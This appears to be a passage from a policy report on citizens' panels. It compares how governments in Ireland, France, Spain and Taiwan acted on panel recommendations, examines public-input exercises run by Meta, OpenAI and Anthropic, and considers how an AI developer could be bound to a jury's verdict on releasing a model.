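Premier Jay Weatherill dropped South Australia's nuclear waste dump after a jury rejected it, but nothing obliged him to. A sponsor that cannot control a verdict can still ignore it or adopt only the parts it already liked. Ireland and France both have mixed records, though people often cite Ireland as proof that governments listen to panels and France as proof that they don't.

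### Ireland's referendums

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so a panel that proposes an amendment is in effect proposing a referendum. In 2012 the government set up a Constitutional Convention of 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. The government promised to respond to each recommendation in parliament within four months and, if it accepted one, to say when it would hold the referendum. In April 2013, 79% of the members backed same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2015.

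In 2016, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, with no politicians, took up abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all circumstances. Most members wanted to replace the ban, and 64% wanted the law to allow abortion for any reason, though they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee studied their report for several months and recommended a limit of 12 weeks. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% voted to lift the ban.

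Other Irish recommendations were rejected, dropped or weakened. On the day Ireland approved same-sex marriage, 73% of voters rejected the Convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. The government agreed to a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, then dropped it. In 2024 voters heavily defeated two amendments that grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, after the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

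Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, attributes the two successes to the fact that many politicians already thought the law on marriage and abortion had to change but feared a backlash. The panels let them share the blame. An AI company could use a jury in the same way if it privately wanted to delay a model but feared its investors' reaction. A company determined to launch would not need a jury for that purpose.

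### France's promise "without filter"

A planned rise in France's carbon tax set off the Yellow Vest protests in 2018. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot would look for socially fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them by regulation. Over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, the members made 149 proposals, with lawyers turning their ideas into draft legal text.

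People understood Macron's "without filter" promise differently. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, describe it as covering the most fully developed proposals. Thierry Pech had co-chaired the committee that ran the convention. In their own text, published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, the members took it to mean that the government would not reword or adapt anything. Macron also promised more than he could guarantee, because a president cannot stop parliament from amending a bill.

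In June 2020 Macron rejected three of the climate convention's 149 proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. He committed to the other 146, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. Ministers then negotiated the details with industry and the convention's members. The resulting climate bill contained fewer than half the proposals, DW reported, and one member, William Aucant, complained that the government "just picked what they wanted". At their last session, in February 2021, members gave the government's decisions an average of 2.5 out of 10 for how close they would bring France to the emissions target, according to Natura Sciences. A referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place, because the Senate would not accept the wording.

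### Why the French counts differ

The French government counted 75 of the Citizens' Convention for Climate's proposals as implemented and 71 as under way, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. The campaign group European Alternatives counted only 15 as effectively implemented. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) and *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) reach figures in between by counting modified proposals separately.

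| Count | Implemented | Modified or under way | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Most of the disagreement is about how to classify weakened proposals. Members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which ended only three routes. Members also wanted to ban advertising that people have not chosen to see. In a table that uses the category "partially implemented", Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) notes that the bill departed from this aim but gave consumers and local councils more control over their exposure. A minister could call either result a success, but both broke the "without filter" promise as the members defined it.

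The figures depend more on whether they include modified proposals than on when they were compiled. Including modified proposals raises Courant's figure from 10% to 47% and the 2025 figure from 20% to 71%, whereas four more years raised the figure without them by only 10 points. Some proposals did advance late. For example, members wanted a tax on cars heavier than 1,400 kg, and the government set the threshold at 1,800 kg in 2022 and lowered it to 1,600 kg in 2024. The government's 98% is the least informative figure, because almost half of the measures it counts were unfinished.

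The 2025 count is probably the fairest. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations, and that the members had put some new ideas on the political agenda. But none of these percentages is weighted by the importance of the proposals. If a jury on an AI model recommended eight small safeguards and a six-month delay, the company could adopt the safeguards, launch on schedule and truthfully report that it had followed 89% of the recommendations.

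### Which proposals survive

Spanish town councils have been similarly selective. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 exercises that municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. The exercises were participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend some public money), strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations, so the results apply to juries only by analogy. The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each exercise. In 2014 they used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal, and excluded 40 on which key informants contradicted each other.

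The councils had carried out 35% of the proposals in full. The rest divided about equally between rejected proposals and those that councils had changed or only partly carried out, such as a weekday activity that ran only at weekends. A statistical model then estimated how each feature of a proposal affected its chances, with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full implementation |
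|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both fully supported it | 46% |
| At least one of them did not | 17% |
| It fitted existing policy | 42% |
| It challenged existing policy | 26% |
| It came from a participatory budget | 51% |
| It came from another kind of exercise | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rejected than cheap ones. The municipality's size, wealth and experience with participation made no significant difference. Proposals from exercises with facilitators, outside consultants and good information were less likely to be rejected, perhaps because a council that pays for these things already intends to listen.

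The effect of internal support may be exaggerated. The interviews took place years later, so officials who had carried out a proposal may have remembered liking it from the start. Font and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably missed some of the worst exercises, which left no records, and that many proposals were modest. A recommendation to hold back an AI model would be expensive, would challenge the company's plans and would probably lack the executives' support. The average of 35% is therefore much too optimistic for such a recommendation.

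Even full implementation doesn't prove that a panel had any influence, since the government might have done the same thing anyway. Pfeffer and his co-authors compared existing government policy with about 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies, in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin. Two-thirds of the recommendations were more ambitious than existing policy, but 27% were roughly equivalent to it, so a government could "adopt" them without doing anything. The researchers also used documents and experts' accounts to trace how decisions came about, and found that some recommendations had changed policy or sped it up, but most had not. Recommendations had an effect mainly where political leaders had delegated authority to the assembly and actively supported it.

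### Governments ask about AI

Governments have made little visible use of what the public tells them about AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three calls for written comments. The United States received 326 comments on models with publicly available weights, Australia received 510 on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI roadmap. Colombia accepted comments for just over a week. Six days after closing the consultation, it published a final roadmap with the same structure and content as the draft. The US agency's report mentioned the consultation but didn't show how it had affected the conclusions.

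Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response. This seems harsh on Australia, where officials published an account of what they had heard and set up a temporary expert group in response to requests for specialist oversight. The people who commented were volunteers, many with a professional interest in AI, so officials had some reason to discount their views, though they would have less reason to discount those of a properly selected jury.

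A sponsor that ignores a jury may lose public support, a risk that Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024) said earlier research had overlooked. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* reports their online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with decisions made by representatives alone, political support was higher if the government adopted all of a panel's recommendations, but lower if it did not adopt them. This gives sponsors a reason to act on what a jury recommends, but also a reason to keep the jury out of public view or never to call one.

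### Devices for binding a sponsor

The simplest way to hold decision-makers to a jury's recommendations is a published promise. The OECD recommends that authorities publicly commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them, and then report on progress. Macron's promise shows that such a commitment achieves little when nobody has defined its terms. Giraudet (2022), reporting on a team that observed the French convention, calls for a stronger commitment structure to govern what happens to an assembly's proposals.

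However, a government's promise can have legal force. The High Court ruled against Britain's nuclear policy in 2007, relying on an earlier government paper that had promised "the fullest public consultation". English courts can hold public bodies to such promises, but the doctrine does not cover private companies.

A duty to reply with reasons forces a sponsor to explain why it rejects a recommendation. Ireland imposed such a duty with a four-month deadline, although the government answered some of the Convention's later reports long after the deadline had passed. A sponsor can also satisfy the duty with a paragraph saying that it considered the advice carefully. A stricter version would require the sponsor to answer each recommendation separately and give the evidence behind every refusal.

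Under a 2019 law in East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members chooses subjects and convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss the recommendations with the assembly and justify any they reject. The Council, which remains in place after each assembly disbands, then follows up on what the politicians agreed to do.

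There is little evidence that standing bodies get better results. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 institutionalised arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, but this measures how popular they are with governments, not whether governments act on their recommendations. A review of 121 articles on climate and energy panels, in LSE's *The impact of deliberative mini-publics*, found gaps in the research on accountability, which a duty to reply is supposed to improve.

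Automatically sending a jury's proposal to a referendum takes the decision away from the sponsor. British Columbia promised in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its 2004 citizens' assembly recommended, and did so in 2005. But the government had also required 60% approval, and the proposal failed with almost 58%. Courant thinks a similar commitment could have protected the French proposals, though the French members chose not to send most of them to a referendum. Referendums suit constitutional questions better than AI releases, since no government will organise a national vote for each new model.

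Participatory budgeting offers the best statistical evidence for binding a sponsor beforehand. The council sets the money aside before anyone makes a proposal, and residents often help monitor the spending. These arrangements probably explain part of the gap between 51% and 30% in the Spanish study. A company sponsoring a jury on AI could do the equivalent by giving something up before the verdict, such as control over the launch date.

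### How a company could bind itself

Nearly all this evidence comes from governments, so applying it to an AI developer requires some inference from general company law. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a board could lawfully resolve to call a jury whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, wait for the verdict and publish a reasoned reply before launching. Directors have wide discretion to decide that such caution is good for the company. But the same board, or a later one, could quickly repeal the resolution.

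A promise to obey the jury would be harder to defend, because directors are legally expected to use their own judgement. The company's charter, its founding document, can limit their powers, and changing it normally requires a shareholder vote. The charter could also create a special share, held by an independent trust, and require the trust's consent before the company launches against a jury's advice. The trust's members would need secure terms and no financial interest in the launch.

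Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people their business affects. This gives directors more legal freedom to follow a jury's recommendations, but the public has little power to make them do so, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

A company could also write the jury into its safety framework. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they break their own frameworks. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

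A fine of that size is tiny compared with the value of a major release. Suppose a company values a release at $2 billion and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a jury will refuse it. Promising to obey the jury then has an expected cost of $200 million. If the promise also earns $300 million in goodwill from customers and regulators, the company has good reason to make it and may be sincere. But if the jury does refuse, keeping the promise costs the full $2 billion, while breaking it costs the $300 million in goodwill and perhaps a $1 million fine. The company would have to face a further penalty of about $1.7 billion for the promise to be worth keeping.

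A company's promise to delay a release is more credible than a promise to do what a jury recommends. If a 60-day delay would cost the same company $100 million, it would lose more than that by breaking its promise. The delay could become the more expensive choice if a rival were about to launch a similar model and take its customers permanently.

A contract could add a penalty, but the other party has to want to enforce it. A large customer might waive the clause to get the model sooner, so an independent trust would be a better party to the contract. Courts may also refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the harm a breach causes, which makes a $1.7 billion penalty risky to rely on. The company could instead deposit a smaller sum with the trust before the jury met and get it back only if it followed the agreed procedure.

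A licence condition would be stronger because the company would need permission before it could earn anything from the model. If Congress passed a licensing law such as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the regulator might be able to withhold a licence until the company had answered the jury point by point. A regulator under pressure to help the industry could waive that condition, so writing the requirement into a statute would be safer. The statute could require a hearing whenever a model crossed a threshold, fix the length of the delay and let an outside body sue if the company launched early. Giving jurors the final decision might raise constitutional objections in the United States, where courts limit how far government can transfer its power to private people. Letting jurors only delay a release would avoid most of that problem.

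## What citizen panels on AI have shown so far

AI developers have consulted tens of thousands of people about their products, and a few governments and charities have run panels on AI. The developers mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, and none promised in advance to do what participants said. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's government did not ask participants whether to release a particular model, or how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer withheld it.

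Most of the evidence on the company exercises comes from the companies and their partners. They published a lot of data, but they chose what to report.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the longest series of consultations, which it calls Community Forums. A pilot in 2022 brought together 257 people to discuss climate misinformation. Meta then held a forum on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality platform, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries by Landemore's count. Meta lists three later forums on AI:

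| Date | Countries | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for how chatbots engage with users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalise their help |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents |

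These forums were deliberative polls, a method that James Fishkin's lab at Stanford promotes. Participants answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. They don't write joint recommendations, so the method falls between an opinion poll and a citizens' jury.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum. Meta chose the four countries. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels there, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as a control group, to answer both surveys without discussion. In the end, 1,545 people attended, 9.4% of those interviewed.

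That rate can't be fairly compared with the lower 4% median for panels in the OECD's database, because YouGov's panel members had already signed up to answer surveys. Participants had therefore selected themselves twice, first by joining the panel and then by agreeing to take part in Meta's forum. Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and weighted the results by traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting can't add the views of people who would never join a survey panel. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar.

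The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against, on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot, remember past conversations, discuss offensive topics, or let users treat it as a romantic partner. Meta worked on the briefing material with Stanford and outside experts, and an advisory committee vetted it and supplied many of the speakers. Software ran the discussions, managing the queue to speak, prompting quiet members and moving each group through the agenda. This probably makes it harder for a facilitator to favour one side, although people still write the agenda that the software follows.

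Participants left with a better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by between four and five points in each of the other three countries. This shift could benefit Meta, which funded the panels, but the briefing can't have been purely promotional, because participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The share who had used a chatbot also rose, by 7 to 12 points, and using one may have changed some participants' opinions.

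The control group helps to separate the effect of the forum from that of the news that month. But its members neither read the briefing nor took part in the discussion, so comparing them with participants can't show how much of the forum's effect came from each. Testing whether Meta's material had influenced people would require a third group that read the briefing but didn't discuss it.

In its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta names one resulting product change. The metaverse forum led to "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public spaces in the company's virtual world. Meta says that the AI forums inform its products and policies more generally and that their effects may take time. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, adds that publishing the results lets other companies,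 researchers and governments use them.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023, OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams to experiment with democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October. Teams could write their own questions or use those OpenAI supplied, such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support or give medical advice.

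In the announcement, OpenAI limited the grants to questions about model behaviour because it could change a model's behaviour as participants recommended and compare the two versions. It also encouraged teams to choose questions that a simple "yes" or "no" could not answer. This is sensible advice for research on methods, but it steers teams away from asking whether to release a model. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

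Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners tried very different things, from video discussions to chatbots that interviewed people about their values, so the programme as a whole had no single method of selection or briefing. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what they learned:

- Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. An AI jury could easily have the same bias.
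- Opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. A verdict from a single weekend may therefore be less stable than it looks.
- One team's process produced guidelines with over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. But every session also had a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant answering certain questions, and they lost every majority vote.

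OpenAI said it would set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who had advised the grant programme, wrote in 2026 that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

The new approach involved much less discussion. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. After pilot studies mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the procedure. Staff chose prompts on sensitive subjects and generated four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, hear from experts or talk to each other.

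OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The company acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

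Researchers and another AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI reviewed these internally, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which it listed as a limitation of the study. The public got some rules changed in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI chose the examples, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make.

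### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to test what would happen if the public wrote one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They came from the two organisations, so the sponsor's own staff helped to design it, run it and assess the results.

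A survey company supplied 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. By that figure, though, the filter may have removed a large minority of the public, including many people who will have to live with AI without having chosen it.

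Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They saw each other's statements but could not argue about them. The researchers wrote 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

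After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers mostly removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also statements they could not use as training principles, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. For the same reason, they would probably have removed a statement that Anthropic should not release the chatbot at all.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers gave each statement a score for agreement across the groups:

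score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement scores 0.72 if 90% of one group and 80% of the other support it. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group. If group A is twice the size of group B, a statement that 95% of A and 40% of B support has the backing of about three-quarters of all participants but scores only 0.38.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and its statements more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

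Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles (the public model) showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics. When a tester asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists are sure it wasn't, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

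This is the best evidence that public input can improve a product, or at least do it no harm. The exercise had much less effect on the product Anthropic sold. *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Anthropic added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. If about half of the 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, it adopted roughly one in fifty of the new ones. Anthropic had not promised to adopt any, and it did test the public's version in full. But Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts but without input from users.

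### Eighty thousand interviews

Anthropic's next large consultation asked participants for their opinions but did not have them write rules. Anthropic first tested an AI interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals, according to its work on the societal effects of AI. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to the interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports 80,508 interviews in one week, across 159 countries and 70 languages.

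Anthropic's interviews were a very large survey of customers, with no random selection and no discussion between participants. 67% were positive about AI, but Anthropic points out that the people interviewed already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a further study of users' wellbeing, but it does not name a rule or product it changed as a result.

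Another of the company's own studies shows how much asking only customers can skew results. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm listed, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. A jury that a developer recruited through its own app would probably include many of them.

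Anthropic's survey also produced a result unfavorable to its own industry. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest score of any institution on the list. The federal government scored 20% and independent experts 43%. However, this was an opinion poll, and Anthropic did not ask respondents to decide anything.

### Taiwan's 200,000 text messages

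Taiwan's government has come closest to testing a large panel on AI regulation. Fake videos of celebrities endorsing investments had become common in online advertisements, and in early 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 random mobile numbers to invite people to an online assembly on AI and "information integrity". According to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), the ministry and the Industrial Technology Research Institute commissioned the assembly, and a university institute organised it with Stanford's lab.

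The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9% of the messages. The organisers selected people from this pool to match the population by age, gender and region, and 447 attended on 23 March. Tang, then the minister, later described them as "statistically the same as the wider polity". This may be fair for age, gender and region, but it doesn't hold for computer use. About 93% of participants needed a computer or the internet for their work, compared with 54% of Taiwanese workers. Some 88% had been to college or beyond. Twelve of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who worked in digital industries, some of whom the organisers had recruited separately.

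The university team wrote the briefing, and seven experts reviewed it. Participants discussed whether large online platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and how the platforms should use AI to detect and label false material. As in Meta's forums, they mostly chose among measures the organisers had listed.

Large majorities supported nearly every proposal on the list, although support usually fell a little after discussion. The biggest change was in support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell from 83% to 56%, perhaps because participants realised that fraudsters would read the disclosures too. Participants also became more likely to see good effects of AI on their lives, and more likely to see bad ones, which suggests that the briefing was not one-sided.

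The sponsor had an interest in one of the questions. Three months earlier, the ministry and the research institute had opened a centre for evaluating AI products, and 88% of participants agreed that the centre should add information integrity to its tests. The proposal is reasonable, but the ministry was in effect asking the public to endorse a larger role for its own centre. Trust in the ministry also rose by nine points during the afternoon, to 68%.

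Tang says the assembly's participants discussed making platforms liable for investment scams that lack a digital signature, and slowing connections to TikTok if it refused to accept the rules. Tang credits the assembly with the liability rules that the government then put into effect, and with the disappearance of deepfake scams from social media. The law exists. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* describes a 2024 act that lets the government fine platforms heavily if they leave up verifiably fake and misleading content.

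It is harder to show that the assembly caused the law. The ministry's list of survey results includes neither digital signatures nor TikTok, though both could have come up in the small groups. The ministry said only that the results were in line with a bill the cabinet had recently proposed. The assembly may have strengthened or sped up a law that the government already wanted. As with Ireland's referendums, that would be useful even if the assembly didn't change the government's mind.

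On 17 April the ministry also discussed the results with large international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to the evaluation centre. None of the developers' own exercises led to a meeting where a public body could put participants' views to several companies at once. But Taiwan's programme did have some connection to the developers. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly* names Anthropic and OpenAI as fellow partners in the international project it belonged to.

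### Twelve people at the AI Fringe

The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023 for politicians, companies and researchers. The campaign group Connected by Data thought ordinary people should be included in some form, so it organised the People's Panel on AI. The Sortition Foundation selected 12 members at random, and a professional firm, Hopkins Van Mil, ran the discussions. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023) lists the Mozilla Foundation among the funders.

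Members spent a week attending the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit, and questioning experts. They were asked to give a verdict on AI and make recommendations to government, industry and others, a much more open brief than any developer or the Taiwanese ministry had set. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists a global governing body for AI first among the panel's recommendations.

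The panel had twelve members, the size of a small citizens' jury, and used a similar method, except that its evidence came largely from events that other people had organised for other audiences. A panel that small can't show what the British public thinks. Its recommendation also went well beyond what Connected by Data could deliver, and the government had not promised to respond.

Other panels have met since. Belgium held one on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024. Two 40-member assemblies followed, one in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents, and one in Snohomish County, Washington, in 2026. Both were much closer in size to a citizens' jury than any of the developers' exercises. In Scotland, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises a report that calls for a permanent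 assembly.

### The exercises side by side

The table compares the best-documented exercises on the five choices a sponsor makes. The last column gives the warning sign from Dorothy Nelkin's nuclear cases that seems most relevant to each exercise.

| Exercise | Question | Selection | Briefing | Discussion | Response | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | Volunteers from opt-in survey panels | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | Small groups, run by software | No specific product change named | Covers how, but not whether |
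| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Model behaviour; OpenAI's list or the team's own | Varied by team | Varied by team | Varied by team | New internal team | Covers how, but not whether |
| OpenAI Model Spec, 2025 | Which answers people prefer | English readers in 19 countries | None; OpenAI chose the examples | None | Some rules changed after internal review | Participants have no experts |
| Anthropic constitution, 2023 | Rules for a chatbot | Survey sample, without people unfamiliar with AI | Researchers' instructions and sample statements | None; people voted on statements | One principle added | Covers how, but not whether |
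| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | Hopes and fears about AI | Any Claude user who accepted | None | None; an AI interviewed each person | Further research | Participants have no experts |
| Taiwan, 2024 | How platforms should use AI, and who should regulate them | Random text messages, then balanced by age, gender and region | University team; seven experts reviewed it | Small groups, run by software | Meeting with companies; link to a fraud law | Sponsor has a stake in one answer |
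| UK People's Panel, 2023 | A verdict on AI | Lottery | Public events and experts | Professional facilitators | Organiser had no power to act | None obvious |

The last column omits two of Nelkin's failures. The first is deciding before consulting, which outsiders can't check for Meta or OpenAI. The second is hiding important facts, which the sponsors had little reason to do because people don't need confidential test results to judge whether a chatbot should be polite. These exercises therefore provide almost no evidence of how a developer would respond if a jury asked to see a safety test that its model had failed. The possibility that the developer would withhold the results is probably the most serious risk in a jury on releases.

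The table suggests a trade-off between the breadth of the question and the sponsor's power to act on the answer. Connected by Data asked the broadest question but had no power to act, while the developers could have acted on almost anything but asked about details. Taiwan's ministry was somewhere in between. With so few cases, this could easily be a coincidence, and the sponsors differed in their subjects, methods and countries. For example, the ministry may have received tougher recommendations than Meta because people dislike fraud more than they dislike overfamiliar chatbots.

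To isolate the sponsor's effect, someone would have to hold everything else constant, as Huang and colleagues did when they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. For example, a university could recruit one pool of volunteers, divide them at random into several juries, and give every jury the same question about a capability threshold. A developer would brief half the juries and a regulator the other half. Until someone tries this, the table can show which opportunities each sponsor had for influencing a panel, but not how much the sponsor used them.

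### How close anyone came to the release question

Taiwan's participants considered the question closest to whether to halt a model. They discussed whether the government should require an AI system that breaks information-integrity standards to suspend operation until it has been reviewed and corrected. Support fell from 90% before the discussion to 84% afterwards, so a large panel can hear the arguments against stopping an AI system and still mostly support it.

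But this question is much easier than deciding on a release, because the system is already in use and someone has found it in breach of a standard. A jury setting a threshold would have to decide what the standard should be, and a jury on a release would have to act before anything had gone wrong. Participants also didn't have to say how much usefulness they would give up. If the ministry had told them that the suspended system also blocked a million fraudulent messages a day, the 84% might have been a lot lower.

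Meta's rules for choosing forum topics would make a release question difficult to ask. The company says a topic should have several possible solutions and affect a whole area of governance, "not just a single product". That rules out a decision on one model, but a general threshold for releasing models could qualify because it would apply to every model Meta builds. It would also meet the company's other two criteria, that a topic be significant and difficult.

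The British panel's brief was broad enough for members to discuss releases. But 12 people with a week to cover all of AI were unlikely to agree on a number for acceptable risk, and the organisers had not prepared them to do so.

### "Participation-washing"

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make an organisation look democratic without giving anyone a say. In 2023, OpenAI listed it among the things that can undermine a democratic process, and asked applicants for its grants to guard against it.

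Claudia Chwalisz makes the fullest criticism of the developers in a speech to a Brussels conference, included in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She objects that developers set the agenda and often leave out key questions, aren't bound by public input, and use methods that fall short of normal standards for citizens' assemblies. Her examples include online-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asks whether an organisation can ever commission genuine oversight of itself, or whether such exercises are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

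Chwalisz's first two complaints are accurate for every company exercise in the table. The third is fair to Anthropic's filter and OpenAI's rankings, but less so to Meta, whose 2023 forum had a control group, expert panels and real discussion. She still calls the experiments building blocks. Her organisation wants governments to use citizens' assemblies, so she is also arguing for the kind of work it does.

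The companies have mostly replied by describing their intentions. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but admitted that the company was still working out how to bring public input into its system. OpenAI said its grants were meant to complement government regulation and could not replace it. OpenAI's answer is better because outsiders can check whether the company cites its consultations when it argues against a law.

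Huang and colleagues make a more philosophical defence. They borrow the argument that people who disagree about values may still accept a result if the procedure was fair, and point out that everyone in their exercise had an equal chance to propose statements and vote. This is true of the 1,002 participants, but the researchers alone decided, among other things, whom to screen out, which statements were irrelevant and where to put the cut-off. To their credit, they listed these decisions and published the data, so anyone who prefers a different cut-off can see what the constitution would have contained.

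### Why the questions stayed small

Co-optation, in which a company gets credit for listening but keeps every decision that matters, would explain the narrow questions. This could happen without a cynical plan, since staff who sincerely want advice about chatbots would produce the same record. But a company that cared only about its image would probably not have published the finding that 15% of Americans trust AI companies, or a list of doubts about the legitimacy of its own method.

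Later exercises have so far not given participants more influence than earlier ones. OpenAI went from funding group discussions to asking individuals to rank answers. Anthropic went from letting people write principles to interviewing them about their hopes. Attendance at Meta's AI forums fell from 1,545 to 887 and then to 503, and the questions were still about how the kind of product Meta makes should behave. Two or three exercises per company make a weak trend, but it counts against the developers' preferred explanation that these were early experiments. OpenAI, for example, called its grants a first step towards "a more global, and more ambitious process", which implies that participants' influence would grow.

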